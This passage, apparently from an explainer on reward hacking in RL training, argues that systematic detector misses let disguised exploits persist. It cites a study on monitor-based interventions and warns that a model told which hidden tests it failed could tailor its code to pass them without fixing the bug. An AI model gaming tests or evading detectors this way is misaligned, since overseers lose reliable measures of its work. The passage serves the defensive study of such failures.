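| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 10% |

The exploits the detector faces have changed, although the detector itself hasn't. A detector that missed 5% of exploits at random would keep catching 95%, because no kind of exploit would have an advantage. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found a similar difference when training language models. A detector's accuracy beforehand was a poor guide to its performance during training, and random errors did less harm than systematic ones.

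If an archive screens programs only on entry, a disguised exploit that gets in can stay. Developers can screen the whole archive again whenever they improve the detector. They can also keep some tests out of the search, but those tests must stay hidden even when a program fails them. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) warns that a model told which hidden tests it failed could adjust its code to pass them without fixing the underlying bug.
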